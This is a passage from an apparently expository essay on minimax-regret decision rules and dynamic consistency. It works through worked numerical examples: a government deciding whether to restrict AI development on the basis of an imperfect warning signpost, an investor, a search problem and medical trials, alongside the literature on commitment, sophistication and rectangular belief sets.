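Suppose the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 10%. Following the signpost has an expected regret of 2.5 in the danger state and 1.4 in the safe state, so its maximum regret is 2.5. Excluding lotteries, this is the lowest of any plan, and restricting now is second at 4. The government therefore lets developers proceed while it watches the signpost, and plans to restrict them only if the signpost crosses its trigger.

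The signpost gives no warning. This is reassuring, but there would also be no warning one time in ten if the system were dangerous. The system could therefore still be either safe or dangerous, and the government recalculates the regret of each option.

*Illustration: the AI table after a quiet signpost*

| | Payoff in danger | Payoff in safe | Maximum regret, remaining options | Maximum regret, original menu |
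|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −6 | −5 | 4 | 5 |
| Proceed | −11 | −1 | 5 | 7 |

Minimax regret now favours restricting, contrary to the plan. This holds whether or not the comparison includes the options the government gave up by waiting.

The government changes its plan because the two calculations treat the signpost's error rates differently. After a quiet signpost, restricting instead of proceeding gains 5 in danger and loses 4 in safe. At the start, the government weighted these amounts by the chance of a quiet signpost in each state, which is 10% in danger and 90% in safe. Restricting after a quiet signpost would then have gained an average of 0.5 in danger and lost an average of 3.6 in safe. Once the government has seen the quiet signpost, it no longer applies these weights and compares a gain of 5 with a loss of 4.

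The comparison is the same after an alarm, so the government restricts whatever evidence it gets by waiting. Its payoffs are −6 in the dangerous state and −5 in the safe state, whereas restricting at the start would have given it −4 in both. Each choice minimised maximum regret, but together they led to a worse result in every state than an option the government originally had.

Making the signpost more accurate doesn't change the recalculation's answer, even at a miss rate of one in a million. If the miss rate is exactly zero, the government keeps to its plan, because a quiet signpost then rules out danger. Allowing the government to randomise helps only in part, since it would still restrict with a probability of about 56% after a quiet signpost, when the plan was to proceed for certain.

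The government can also make the opposite error. Suppose a late restriction in the safe state yields −8 instead of −5, perhaps because businesses have come to depend on the technology. The plan still has a maximum regret of 2.5 at the start. At the second stage, restricting has a regret of 7 and proceeding has a regret of 5, so the government lets developers carry on even after an alarm. The relative size of the two losses determines which signal it ignores, however reliable the signpost is.

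A government that had treated every possible signal error as a separate scenario would not have reversed itself, because it would have restricted at the start.

### Why the evidence has no weight

Halpern and Leung (2018) note that minimax regret ranks options in the same way as a rule that considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the states and minimises the largest expected regret. Updating each assignment on the quiet signpost by Bayes' rule lowers a 50% probability of danger to 10%, and a 99% probability to about 92%. But a 99.9% probability falls only to about 99.1%, and higher starting probabilities fall even less. Because the rule considers every starting probability, the updated probabilities of danger still cover the whole range from zero to one.

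*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) states the general result that if an observation was possible in every state, updating the full set of probabilities in this way leaves it unchanged, so the planner learns nothing.

In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) reach a similar conclusion about medical tests. They consider a statistician who knows a test's error rates but begins with almost no beliefs about how common the disease is. The statistician's probabilities that the next person is ill range from zero to one before any tests, and still do after any number of tests, as long as both error rates are above zero, however small. Piatti and colleagues take this as evidence against starting real statistical work from such extreme ignorance.

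Halpern and Leung illustrate the same problem with a delivery robot that has dropped 1,000 cupcakes. Its two hypotheses are that one cupcake is broken and that ten are. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 990 are intact. If ten were broken, they would have to be the last ten, which is extraordinarily unlikely. But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, it has no way to record that the ten-broken hypothesis has become far less credible than the other.

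Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals by imagining that the planner plays against a bookie who chooses the probabilities. They study worst-case expected loss, but the explanation also applies to regret. The planner's initial calculation suits a game in which the bookie must choose before the signal arrives, while its recalculation suits one in which the bookie chooses after seeing the signal.

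One of their examples closely resembles the AI table. The bookie chooses between two probability distributions, one that makes a particular signal likely and one that makes it unlikely. If the bookie chose before the signal, the planner can infer from it which distribution the bookie probably picked. If the bookie chooses afterwards, the planner can't infer anything about the choice from the signal and is as uncertain as before.

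Whether an AI system is dangerous is normally settled before anyone reads the signpost. A government that restricts after a quiet reading is guarding against an opponent who could see the reading and then make the system dangerous. That might be sensible against attackers who time their attacks to gaps in monitoring, but it makes little sense when the uncertainty is about a fixed property of the system.

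Grünwald and Halpern also point out that a planner can be worse off for having the chance to learn, because in the late game the bookie learns too. The government that waited was worse off for having that chance, even though it had no opponent.

### Giving up a search early

Auster and Che's searcher also changes her worst case as evidence comes in. She faces a number of closed boxes, each of which contains either a prize or nothing, and pays a fee to open one. She considers every distribution of prizes possible. If all the fees are the same and there are not too many boxes, her best plan is to make a single random decision at the start. She either walks away or searches until she finds a prize or runs out of boxes. With n boxes, a prize worth u and a fee of c, Auster and Che find that she should search with probability

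(u − c) / (u + (n − 1)c/2)

Suppose there are three boxes, the prize is worth 10 and the fee is 2. She should start searching with a probability of 2/3 and, once she starts, continue to the end. But if the first box is empty and she recalculates, she faces a new problem with two boxes, and the formula gives a probability of 8/11 for continuing. After a second empty box, it gives 4/5. If all three boxes are empty, the chance that she opens them all falls from the planned 67% to about 39%.

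A regret-minimiser abandons its plan because it recalculates the least favourable prior at the second stage. This prior is the set of probabilities over states that makes the planner's smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. In this example, it initially gives a 50% probability that there is no prize. Finding one box empty should raise that to 60%, at which continuing is still worthwhile. But the least favourable prior for the new two-box problem puts it at about 64%, which is higher than the evidence supports. At that probability, continuing and stopping are equally good, so the planner randomises again.

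A research programme could lose momentum in this way. Its managers might commit to a full series of experiments, get a null result from the first, and then reassess the programme less favourably than they would have under their original reasoning.

### When the plan itself looks wrong

In the AI table and the search problem, the recalculation seems to be at fault. Lim and Park show that the plan can also be at fault. They begin with a familiar case. A drug regulator publishes its rule for approving new drugs, receives trial data that meets every condition, and rejects the drug anyway. The regulator may have seen something in the results that makes the rule hard to defend.

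They illustrate this with a medical trial that assigns each patient to one of two treatments by a fair coin flip. For each treatment, the minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients who received it from the number of successes, and recommends the treatment with the higher score. In an example that Lim and Park take from Stoye, the old treatment succeeds for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule recommends the old treatment, even though its success rate is 55% and the new one's is 99%.

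Most doctors would rightly abandon the rule at this point. Lim and Park ask what someone would have to believe to keep following it, and prove that every least favourable prior for this trial puts all its probability on cases where the two success rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of less than 2. Following the rule therefore makes sense only for someone who dismisses the trial's results.

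The example is extreme, since fair coin flips would almost never divide 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in simulated trials with 1,000 patients, Lim and Park find that the rule sometimes recommends the old treatment when a standard statistical test favours the new one. This disagreement is most common when success rates are close to 0 or 100%. The rate of catastrophic AI failures would, one hopes, also be close to 0, so a threshold that minimised maximum regret in theory could look equally hard to defend after the data were collected.

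## Conditions under which regret-based plans stay consistent

A regret-minimising planner can avoid preference reversals only by giving something up. What it must give up depends on whether it still counts forgone options and whether evidence arrives between the stages.

### If only open options count

Hayashi asks what consistency demands of a planner who considers only the options still open. At each stage the planner names a favourite complete plan, as if it could commit to that plan for good. Full consistency has two parts:

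- If the planner's second-stage choices, made with every option still open, add up to a certain plan, that plan must also be a favourite at the start.
- Every favourite at the start must have a first step after which the planner willingly carries out the rest.

Hayashi proves that if a planner meets both conditions in every decision problem, its later choices cannot depend on the menu. An option it would choose from a large menu must still be among its choices from any smaller menu that contains it.

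The AI version of Hayashi's example shows why. If the government leaves the moratorium, staged controls and fast deployment all open until next year, it will choose staged controls then, so by the first condition they are also a favourite this year. If it must instead impose the moratorium this year or lose it, the three complete plans are the same, so staged controls are still a favourite. But once the moratorium lapses, the government switches to fast deployment, so no first step leads to staged controls, which breaks the second condition.

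Within Hayashi's family of regret-based rules, only expected-value maximisation is independent of the menu in this way. The theorem allows one small exception at the first stage, where the planner may hold several views about how likely the first piece of news is but needs a single set of probabilities for everything after that. In the AI table, the government could be unsure how often the signpost will sound an alarm, but it would need one probability of danger after an alarm and another after a quiet reading. Hayashi notes that this exception disappears if an extra stage with no news comes first.

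### Keeping the menu fixed

Hayashi's proof depends on the benchmark changing when the moratorium lapses. Halpern and Leung separate the menu's two roles, which are to list the planner's options and to set the benchmark. The list of options has to shrink over time, but the benchmark can stay the same. Halpern and Leung prove that a regret-minimiser never reverses its plan if the benchmark menu stays fixed and the planner learns nothing about the state.

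A regret-based plan stays consistent when the benchmark is fixed and no news arrives, because each plan's maximum regret then never changes. As time passes, some plans become unavailable but no new ones appear, so the plan that started with the lowest maximum regret still has the lowest among those that remain. In the AI example, staged controls still have a maximum regret of 3 and fast deployment still has 4, so the government introduces the controls.

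Halpern and Leung also show that a planner must count forgone options to avoid reversals in general. Their argument uses two decision trees that become identical after the first move but have different best plans at the start. The AI payoffs can illustrate this with two countries that both left development open and now face the same choice between staged controls and fast deployment. The best plan was staged controls in the first country, where a moratorium would have yielded 5 in danger, and fast deployment in the second, where it would have yielded only 2. A government that ignores forgone options will make the same choice in both countries, so in one of them it must abandon its plan.

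### When the planner learns

Even with a fixed menu, a regret-based plan can become inconsistent once evidence arrives. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the general problem for planners who use a set of probability models. The rule with the best worst-case average before the data arrive does not always prescribe the action with the best worst case afterwards.

Halpern and Leung give an example in which the planner reverses its plan no matter what it learns. A student has played on the first day and must decide whether to study on the second. The exam may be hard or easy, and short or long.

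*Halpern and Leung's second student: regret of each plan*

| | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, then study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play on both days | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

She has two probability models. In the first, which has a weight of 1, the exam is certain to be hard and short. In the second, which has a weight of 0.6, the other three cases are equally likely. To score a plan, she multiplies its expected regret under each model by that model's weight and takes the larger result. Studying scores 1 and playing scores 1.2, so she plans to study.

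Before the second day, she learns whether the exam is hard. She multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what she learned, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. If the exam is hard, the second model's weight drops to 0.2, and playing scores 0.6 against 1 for studying. If the exam is easy, the first model's weight drops to 0, and playing scores 1.5 against 2.5 for studying. She plays in both cases because playing has the lower score.

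Halpern and Leung call this way of changing the weights likelihood updating. They recommend it only where a stable process generates the observations, as when someone repeatedly tosses the same coin. It does remove the reversal in the AI table with 10% error rates. Suppose the government gives every starting probability of danger a weight of 1 and then sees a quiet signpost. The probability of a quiet signpost is 10% if danger is certain and 90% if safety is certain, so the weight on certain danger falls to one ninth. With regret measured against the original menu, restricting scores 5 and proceeding scores 1, so the government proceeds as planned. After an alarm, restricting scores 2 and proceeding scores 7, so it restricts.

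The student used the same updating and still reversed, so the cure isn't general. Halpern and Leung prove that a planner with a fixed menu has no reversals if its choices satisfy four axioms. The central one links choices before and after news. A plan that is among the best whatever the news must be among the best beforehand, and in that case a plan that some possible news would rule out cannot be. The other three are milder:

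- The planner treats two plans alike if they lead to the same outcomes in every state still possible.
- It always chooses at least one of the available plans.
- A plan chosen from a long list stays chosen when the list gets shorter.

To see why these conditions suffice, suppose the planner starts with a favourite plan and drops it after an alarm. The planner could combine a plan that is best after an alarm with one that is best after a quiet reading. The combined plan is best whatever the news, so by the central axiom it was among the best at the start. By the same axiom, the dropped plan was not among the best at the start, so it could not have been a favourite.

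A second theorem translates the axioms into a condition on regret. They hold in every decision problem exactly when regret is separable, meaning that the planner can calculate it one stage at a time. For two possible signals, and with w for a model's weight, separability requires

regret of f = max over models of w × [P(alarm) × regret of f after an alarm + P(quiet) × regret of f after a quiet reading]

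It also requires that any positive regret after one signal affect the total. A planner with a single probability model meets the condition automatically.

The AI table does not meet this condition. If the government updates each starting probability separately and leaves the weights unchanged, following the signpost has a regret of 5 after an alarm, because the alarm may be false, and 7 after a quiet reading, because the signpost may have missed danger. The probability of an alarm is between 10% and 90%, so the stage-by-stage total can reach 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, whereas the plan's maximum expected regret at the start was 2.5. With likelihood updating, the total is 1.9, which also differs from 2.5. The government still keeps to its plan in this table, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would in other tables.

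### Rectangularity and its price

Separability is hard to check directly, so Halpern and Leung give a condition on the planner's models, rectangularity, which they adapt from Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002). Epstein and Schneider prove that a planner who maximises worst-case expected payoff is consistent exactly when its set of models is rectangular and it updates each model by Bayes' rule. Halpern and Leung's third theorem is the counterpart for regret with a fixed menu. Under technical conditions on the set of models, the central axiom holds if and only if the weighted models satisfy a version of rectangularity.

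A set of models is rectangular if it contains every model that results from combining the probability of the next signal from any member, the beliefs that follow an alarm from any member, and the beliefs that follow a quiet reading from any member. Any set that is not rectangular has a smallest rectangular set containing it, and Epstein and Schneider describe that larger set as what a planner needs to reason backwards from the last stage.

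Suppose two research teams advise a government about the signpost.

*Illustration: two models and their most extreme recombinations*

| | Probability of alarm | Danger after alarm | Danger after quiet | Danger overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 2% | 18.8% |
| Highest recombination | 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Lowest recombination | 20% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |

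Suppose the government cannot act this year, perhaps because its legal powers are not yet in force, and next year will face the late payoffs from the AI table. Proceeding then has a regret of 5 in the danger state, and restricting has a regret of 4 in the safe state. With only the two original models, the maximum expected regret is 1.3 for proceeding whatever the signpost shows and 1.72 for following the signpost. The government therefore plans to proceed even if the signpost shows an alarm.

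When the alarm sounds, the probability of danger under Model 1 becomes 90%. Proceeding now has a maximum expected regret of 4.5, compared with 2.8 for restricting, which comes from Model 2. The government therefore restricts, contrary to its plan, although it has lost no options. At the start, the risk of proceeding after an alarm added little to expected regret under Model 1, because alarms are rare under that model. Once an alarm has sounded, its rarity no longer reduces the regret.

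Adding the missing recombinations removes the reversal by changing the plan. The enlarged set has eight combinations, including one in which alarms are both common and reliable. Evaluated at the start, ignoring an alarm has a maximum expected regret of 2.9 under this set, compared with 1.88 for following the signpost. The government therefore plans to restrict after an alarm, and it follows that plan when an alarm comes.

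In exchange, it has to take seriously a 58% probability of danger, although neither team believes this and no weighted average of their models goes above 26%. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, interpret the enlargement as adding new experts to the original group until the set is rectangular. The new experts can change a decision on which the original ones agreed. In the two-option AI table, both teams' estimates are below the 40% at which an expected-value planner would restrict. A planner who maximises worst-case expected payoff would also proceed on the teams' advice, because the worst case is −2.6 for proceeding and −4 for restricting. After the enlargement, the worst case for proceeding is −5.8, so that planner restricts.

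The drawback is greater still when the planner starts from every possible probability of danger. In the AI table with 10% error rates, the recombinations then include a signpost that is always wrong, with danger after every quiet reading and safety after every alarm. This case produces the figure of 6.8, which is close to the 7 that results from treating each signal error as a separate scenario. A government that adopted the enlarged set would restrict at once, for a maximum regret of 4. It would be consistent because it had discarded what it knew about the signpost's accuracy.

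Rectangularity also depends on what the planner will observe and when. Epstein and Schneider fix the sequence of observations in advance, and a set that is rectangular for one signpost need not be rectangular for another. Hayashi shows that, for a planner who ignores forgone options, rectangularity prevents reversals caused by news but not those caused by options closing. Halpern and Leung themselves say that rectangularity often fails in practice.

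### Why Epstein and Le Breton's theorem does not apply

The title of an earlier paper, *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993), seems to rule all of this out. Epstein and Le Breton assume that a planner is dynamically consistent and satisfies Savage's axioms of rational choice, apart from the sure-thing principle (roughly, that states in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them). They conclude that the planner must hold a single probability distribution and update it by Bayes' rule.

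A regret-minimiser with a fixed menu can be consistent without doing this because it violates one of the remaining axioms, which Halpern and Leung identify as an axiom about bets. Under this axiom, someone who considers one event at least as good to bet on as another should keep that ranking when the prizes change, as long as winning is still better than losing.

The counterexample has three states and three probability models. The planner bets on the first or second state and receives a poor fixed payoff if the third occurs. When winning pays 10 and losing pays 7, both bets have a maximum expected regret of 15, so the planner is indifferent. When winning pays 20 and losing pays 1, the maximum expected regret is 16.5 for betting on the first state and 16 for betting on the second, so the planner strictly prefers the second. With the smaller stakes, the largest regret comes from the model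 in which the third state is certain. It is the same for both bets, so the maximum does not reflect how they differ under the other models.

This counts for or against regret depending on how compelling one finds the axiom. The axiom lets an observer infer from someone's bets which event they consider more likely. A planner who violates it has no such ranking of events by likelihood, and minimax regret is meant for planners who lack one.

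### Updating the least favourable prior

Lim and Park obtain consistency without enlarging the set of models. They treat minimax regret as a game against an opponent who chooses the probabilities. If the game has an equilibrium, the opponent's choice is a least favourable prior, and the planner's rule maximises expected value under it. Lim and Park prove that what the rule prescribes after a signal also maximises expected value under that prior updated by Bayes' rule, provided the prior gives the signal positive probability.

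Their proof also combines plans. Suppose that after some signal, another action did better against the updated prior than the one the minimax-regret rule chooses. A rule that switched to this action after that signal, and otherwise stayed the same, would do better against the original prior. But the minimax-regret rule was already the best response to that prior, so no such action exists.

If the government in the AI table with 10% error rates may randomise, its best strategy is to restrict now with probability 0.216 and otherwise wait and follow the signpost. Expected regret is then 1.96 in both states, compared with 2.5 for following the signpost without randomising. Under the least favourable prior, the probability of danger is 51%, and restricting now and following the signpost are equally good. After the wait, restricting is better than proceeding if the probability of danger is above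 4/9 (about 44%).

*Illustration: the probability of danger behind the government's choices*

| | At the start | After quiet | After alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the original prior | 51% | 10% | 90% |
| Recalculating at the second stage | 51% | 44% | 44% |

A government that updates the original prior follows its plan, proceeding after a quiet reading and restricting after an alarm. If it instead recalculates the least favourable prior, the result is 4/9, the switching point, whatever the signpost shows.

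### Whether to accept beliefs that come from the menu

Lim and Park present their result as a rationalisation of the rule and don't claim that the planner believes the least favourable prior. It would be a strange belief, because it depends on the available options. In the two-option AI table, the least favourable prior puts danger at 40%. Adding the option to accelerate raises this to 47%. Adding the wait-and-learn options to the original two raises it to 51%, or to 60% if the signpost is perfect. None of these changes adds evidence about whether AI is dangerous, so a government that buys a monitoring system could not honestly tell its citizens that it therefore considers danger 51% likely.

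An expected-value planner with the same signpost would choose to follow it for any starting probability of danger between about 29% and 51%, and would then keep to the plan. A government whose own estimate falls in that range therefore has a reason to follow the signpost that doesn't depend on which options are on the menu. If its estimate is well outside the range, the least favourable prior gives it a consistent plan but no good reason to carry it out.

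Lim and Park suggest a test for such cases. The planner updates the least favourable prior on the data and asks whether anyone could reasonably hold the resulting belief. The rule for the lopsided medical trial fails this test. The AI plan does fairly well, since its updated probabilities of 10% after a quiet reading and 90% after an alarm both agree with the evidence.

In Lim and Park's example, a planner uses two studies to decide whether to adopt a policy. The effect in the first study's population may differ from the effect in the target population by up to 2 units, and the effect in the second study's population by up to 1. Each estimate has a standard error of 1. The minimax-regret rule ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second study's estimate is at least zero. If the estimates are 5 and −0.05, the rule rejects the policy, although the first study still implies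 a gain of about 1 after deductions for statistical error and the full 2-unit difference in populations. To defend the rejection, the planner would have to believe that the true effect is either about 1.13 or about −1.13 units, and that the first study's estimate is nearly two standard errors above the highest effect this allows in that study's population. An AI regulator might face a similar choice between extensive laboratory tests and a small amount of evidence from real use.

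Lim and Park's alternative is to build the later reasoning into the original score. The planner specifies how likely each signal z is, and also a set of beliefs Q(z) that it will use after seeing that signal. It then chooses the rule that minimises

the average over signals z of [the largest expected regret of the rule's action over beliefs in Q(z)]

Each signal has its own term, so the planner can minimise the total by choosing the best action for each signal separately, which makes the plan consistent. A parallel criterion uses the worst expected payoff instead of regret, and Lim and Park give axioms that characterise both. The beliefs in Q(z) could come from a confidence region instead of Bayesian updating, as in Charles Manski's 2021 "as-if" approach, where the planner acts as though the truth must lie within its estimated range.

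The planner still has to supply probabilities for the signals. Lim and Park consider this easier than supplying them for the states, because an economist, for example, may know what results studies of cash-transfer programmes usually produce without having a view about every way a programme could affect people. The probabilities don't affect what the planner does after a signal, but they can determine whether it should wait for one. Suppose the government expects to estimate the probability of danger at between 5% and 20% after a quiet reading, and between 60% and 95% after an alarm. If it measures regret against the original AI menu, it should wait if the probability of an alarm is between about 29% and 50%. It should proceed at once if the probability is lower, and restrict at once if it is higher. Few signposts for catastrophic AI risk have a record that could be used to estimate this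 probability.

Lim and Park also compare the rules using data from Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment on 500 men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers corrected this belief for half of the men, and the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23.5% to 32%. Lim and Park divide the men into subgroups and ask which subgroups a policymaker should inform. In 18 subgroups, following the minimax-regret rule means withholding the information even though a conventional test favours providing it. The test result is significant at the 5% level in two of these subgroups and at the 10% level in the other 16.

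One of these subgroups had 30 informed men, of whom 7 signed up, and 16 uninformed men, of whom 1 did. Under the scoring used for the medical trial, the informed men get −8 and the uninformed men −7, so minimax regret recommends withholding the information. The as-if rule recommends providing it, because the sign-up rate was higher among the informed men. Minimax regret also sometimes errs the other way, recommending the information where its estimated effect is negative. Both errors come from unequal group sizes.

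The 18 cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the subgroups are small and overlap. The as-if rule agrees with the conventional test in all of them, but Lim and Park prove that it must agree whenever the test favours providing the information. The comparison also does not show which rule would have led to better results, since nobody knows the true effect in each subgroup. It does show that minimax regret can produce recommendations that are hard to defend with ordinary data, not only in examples designed to expose its flaws.

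## Committing, anticipating the reversal, or counting past options

Hayashi's investor plans to sell his stock if the price falls, but keeps it when the price does fall. He could commit to the sale in advance, or foresee his change of mind and choose his first move accordingly. He could also continue to compare his later options with selling at the start, even though he can no longer do that. Economists and philosophers disagree about which of these a rational planner should do.

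### What each response is worth

An investor can commit by placing a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price drops to a set level. The planned sale then goes ahead, and his maximum regret stays at 11.

Without such an order, he can follow a rule that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1955. Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that Strotz's planner picks the best of the plans that he will actually carry out. Economists call this sophistication, or consistent planning. The investor knows that he will hold after a fall. He will also hold after a rise, because holding then has a regret of 4 and selling has a regret of 14. He can therefore either hold throughout, with a maximum regret of 16, or sell at once, with a maximum regret of 19. He holds, and his maximum regret is 5 higher than it would be if he could commit. Measured against the original benchmark,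 a stop-loss order would be worth a fee of up to 5.

Foresight doesn't help this investor, because an investor who didn't foresee the reversal would also hold throughout. It does help the government in the AI table when the signpost has 10% error rates. Without foresight, that government plans to follow the signpost but then restricts whatever the reading is. If it foresees this, it restricts at once.

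*Illustration: maximum regret under each response, measured against the original menu*

| | Investor | AI table with 10% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the plan | 11 | 2.5 |
| Foresee the reversal | 16 | 4 |
| Recalculate without foreseeing it | 16 | 5 |
| Recalculate and count past options | 11 | 5 |

A commitment can work even if the penalty for breaking it is much smaller than the commitment is worth. Suppose the investor forfeits a deposit of 2 if he fails to sell after a fall. Holding then yields 2 or −18, and selling still yields −7. Selling has a regret of 9 and holding has a regret of 11, so he sells. Any deposit above 1 is enough. In the AI table, a penalty above 0.5 would keep the government to its plan after a quiet reading. The penalty would have to apply to a government that restricts *without* an alarm, which might be hard to defend in public.

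Counting past options restores the sale without a broker or deposit, because it raises the regret of holding after a fall to 16, above the 11 for selling. Halpern and Leung suggest a graded version, in which options that lapsed long ago count for less. If the investor multiplies any regret about the lapsed option by a weight, he still sells if the weight is above 11/16, or about 69%. But counting past options doesn't help the government, which restricts after a quiet reading whether or not it counts its forgone options.

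### Whether the past should matter

On the consequentialist view, a planner should consider only the future. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, points out that a planner decides what to do at a later stage only after reaching it, and treats that stage as the start of a new problem. Earlier intentions play no part in the decision, so they cannot conflict with what the planner does.

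By itself this only redescribes the investor's problem, since he still ends up with a maximum regret of 16. But Hammond also requires that a single rule for choosing among achievable results explain the planner's behaviour in every decision tree. A regret-minimising government violates this requirement, because it ends up with staged controls if the moratorium stays open until next year and with fast deployment if the moratorium lapses first. The timing of the choices arguably shouldn't matter so much when the government learns nothing between them. Hammond argues that a planner who meets the requirement, along with a continuity condition, must maximise expected utility.

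The economist Mark Machina questioned this view in 1989, describing it as snipping off the decision tree at the present choice and throwing the rest away. He objected that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has failed to come about. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. The child who loses points out that the mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away, and asks for another toss. The mother can reasonably refuse, because that child has already had a chance.

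Machina's example is persuasive because fairness depends on what happened earlier. The investor's missed chance to sell, however, doesn't change how much money he will have, so he needs some other reason to let it affect his next move. Halpern and Leung's reason is that people do think this way, as when they compare a new job with the career they might have had, and that the resulting behaviour can be more sensible, as with their procrastinating student.

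The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute planner carries out a plan because it has adopted the plan, without needing a broker or a penalty. McClennen treats this as a form of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. The practical argument for resolute choice is that a resolute planner can avoid any trap that a sophisticated one can, and usually gives up less to do so. The resolute investor has a maximum regret of 11 instead of 16, and the resolute government has one of 2.5 instead of 4.

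McClennen observes that Strotz's technical analysis deals largely with people who overvalue the near future. Such people have a weakness to overcome, whereas a regret-minimiser only has a later calculation that conflicts with an earlier one, and sometimes the later one is right. In Lim and Park's lopsided medical trial, for example, a resolute regulator would recommend a treatment that worked for 55% of patients over one that worked for 99%.

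Hammond gives another reason to be wary of resolve. Planners work with simplified models, and by the second stage they often know more about what those models left out. Hammond therefore recommends enriching the model before each new decision. A binding commitment may prevent this. The stop-loss order, for example, would sell the stock even if the price had fallen on a false rumour that the investor had since seen corrected.

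### Refusing to look at the evidence

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008; a later version appeared in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a rule that leads to reversals is itself irrational. Their test is whether people would be embarrassed by their choices after having them explained, without being given new information. They criticize rules for people who dislike unknown probabilities and explicitly leave minimax regret aside, but one of their main examples also applies to it.

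An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and a person chooses between winning 10 if it is black or yellow and winning 10 if it is red or yellow. The second bet has a known two-in-three chance of winning, but the first bet's chance could be as low as one in three. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case therefore chooses the second.

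Now suppose the person will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is between one third and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds. The person now prefers black, contrary to the plan. Minimax regret over the same probabilities gives the same reversal. At the start, the maximum expected regret is 3.3 for the bet that includes red and 6.7 for the bet that includes black. Once yellow is ruled out, it is 10 for red and 6.7 for black.

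A person who foresees the switch would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should be embarrassed. A person who doesn't foresee the switch can do even worse, by paying a small fee to learn the colour and ending up with a bet they could have had for free.

The government in the AI table can make either mistake. If it doesn't foresee its reversal, it ends up worse off in both states than if it had restricted at once. If it does, it gives up a signpost that is right nine times in ten. The signpost would be worth nothing to this government even if waiting did no harm, although following it would then reduce maximum regret from 4 to 0.6.

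Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to letting the past count, which they liken to the sunk-cost fallacy. In their example, the person sticks to the original plan, but can first pay to add a prize of 10 for a yellow ball. If the price is 3, the person pays and, on learning that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red. If the price is above 3.3, the person doesn't pay, and bets on black after the same news. The price therefore determines which colour the person bets on, even though it is irrelevant to that choice.

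Siniscalchi replies that a theory of choice can fully satisfy only two of three conditions: allowing every attitude to unknown probabilities, ignoring the past, and guaranteeing that people keep to their plans. Each pair gives a coherent theory, so Siniscalchi considers the choice among them a matter of taste.

He also denies that the person in the urn example dislikes information. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 need not enjoy risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. Similarly, learning the colour brings information but also removes the ability to commit. With commitment, information can never hurt, because the person can plan to ignore it. In the AI table, the signpost lowers maximum regret from 4 to 2.5 with commitment. Losing commitment raises the maximum regret of waiting from 2.5 to 5, which more than cancels the gain.

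Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people may reasonably commit themselves against a craving for cigarettes, because they cannot reason the craving away. They say a decision rule is different because people can change it. Siniscalchi agrees that anyone unhappy with a rule's results should discard it, but answers that theorists should accept the preferences of people who have reconsidered and kept them.

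Both sides therefore agree that a planner who dislikes the reversal should change the rule, but they disagree about whether a reasonable person could examine the reversal and keep the rule. Keeping it seems hard to defend for the AI government, because its second calculation gives the same answer whatever the signpost shows. Siniscalchi's defence is stronger where the later decision-maker is someone else, such as a newly elected government with its own way of weighing regrets. The first government then has to take its successor's choices as given.

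### Solving the last stage first

An expected-value planner can solve the last stage of a problem, use the answer to solve the stage before, and continue back to the start. This works because the best way to continue from any point doesn't depend on how the planner got there. A regret-minimiser who works backwards using only the options that are still open can miss the best plan, as the investor does when he ends up holding throughout.

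The investor can repair the method by changing how he scores each price path. If he uses its regret against the original benchmark and then works backwards, he finds the best plan.

The repair requires the decision-maker to remember more about the past. If future price moves depend only on today's price, an expected-value investor needs to know only that price, but a regret-minimiser also needs to know the highest price so far, because it affects how much he will regret not having sold earlier.

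Even the repaired method fails when the signal can be wrong. In the AI table, a government that works backwards against the original benchmark still restricts after either reading. To find the best plan, it has to keep two numbers for each action, one for each state. Each number is the action's regret in that state multiplied by the probability of the reading in that state.

*Illustration: contributions to expected regret, with 10% error rates*

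| | Danger | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed after a quiet reading | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Restrict after a quiet reading | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Proceed after an alarm | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Restrict after an alarm | 1.8 | 0.5 |

After each reading, one action is better in the danger state and the other in the safe state, so the government cannot yet discard either. It must add a quiet row to an alarm row to find that proceeding after quiet and restricting after an alarm gives 2.5 and 1.4, and that 2.5 is the smallest maximum of the four combinations. With 20 possible readings, there would be over a million combinations. A planner willing to randomise can avoid listing them by using linear programming, which sets the probabilities for all the stages together, with one constraint for each state.

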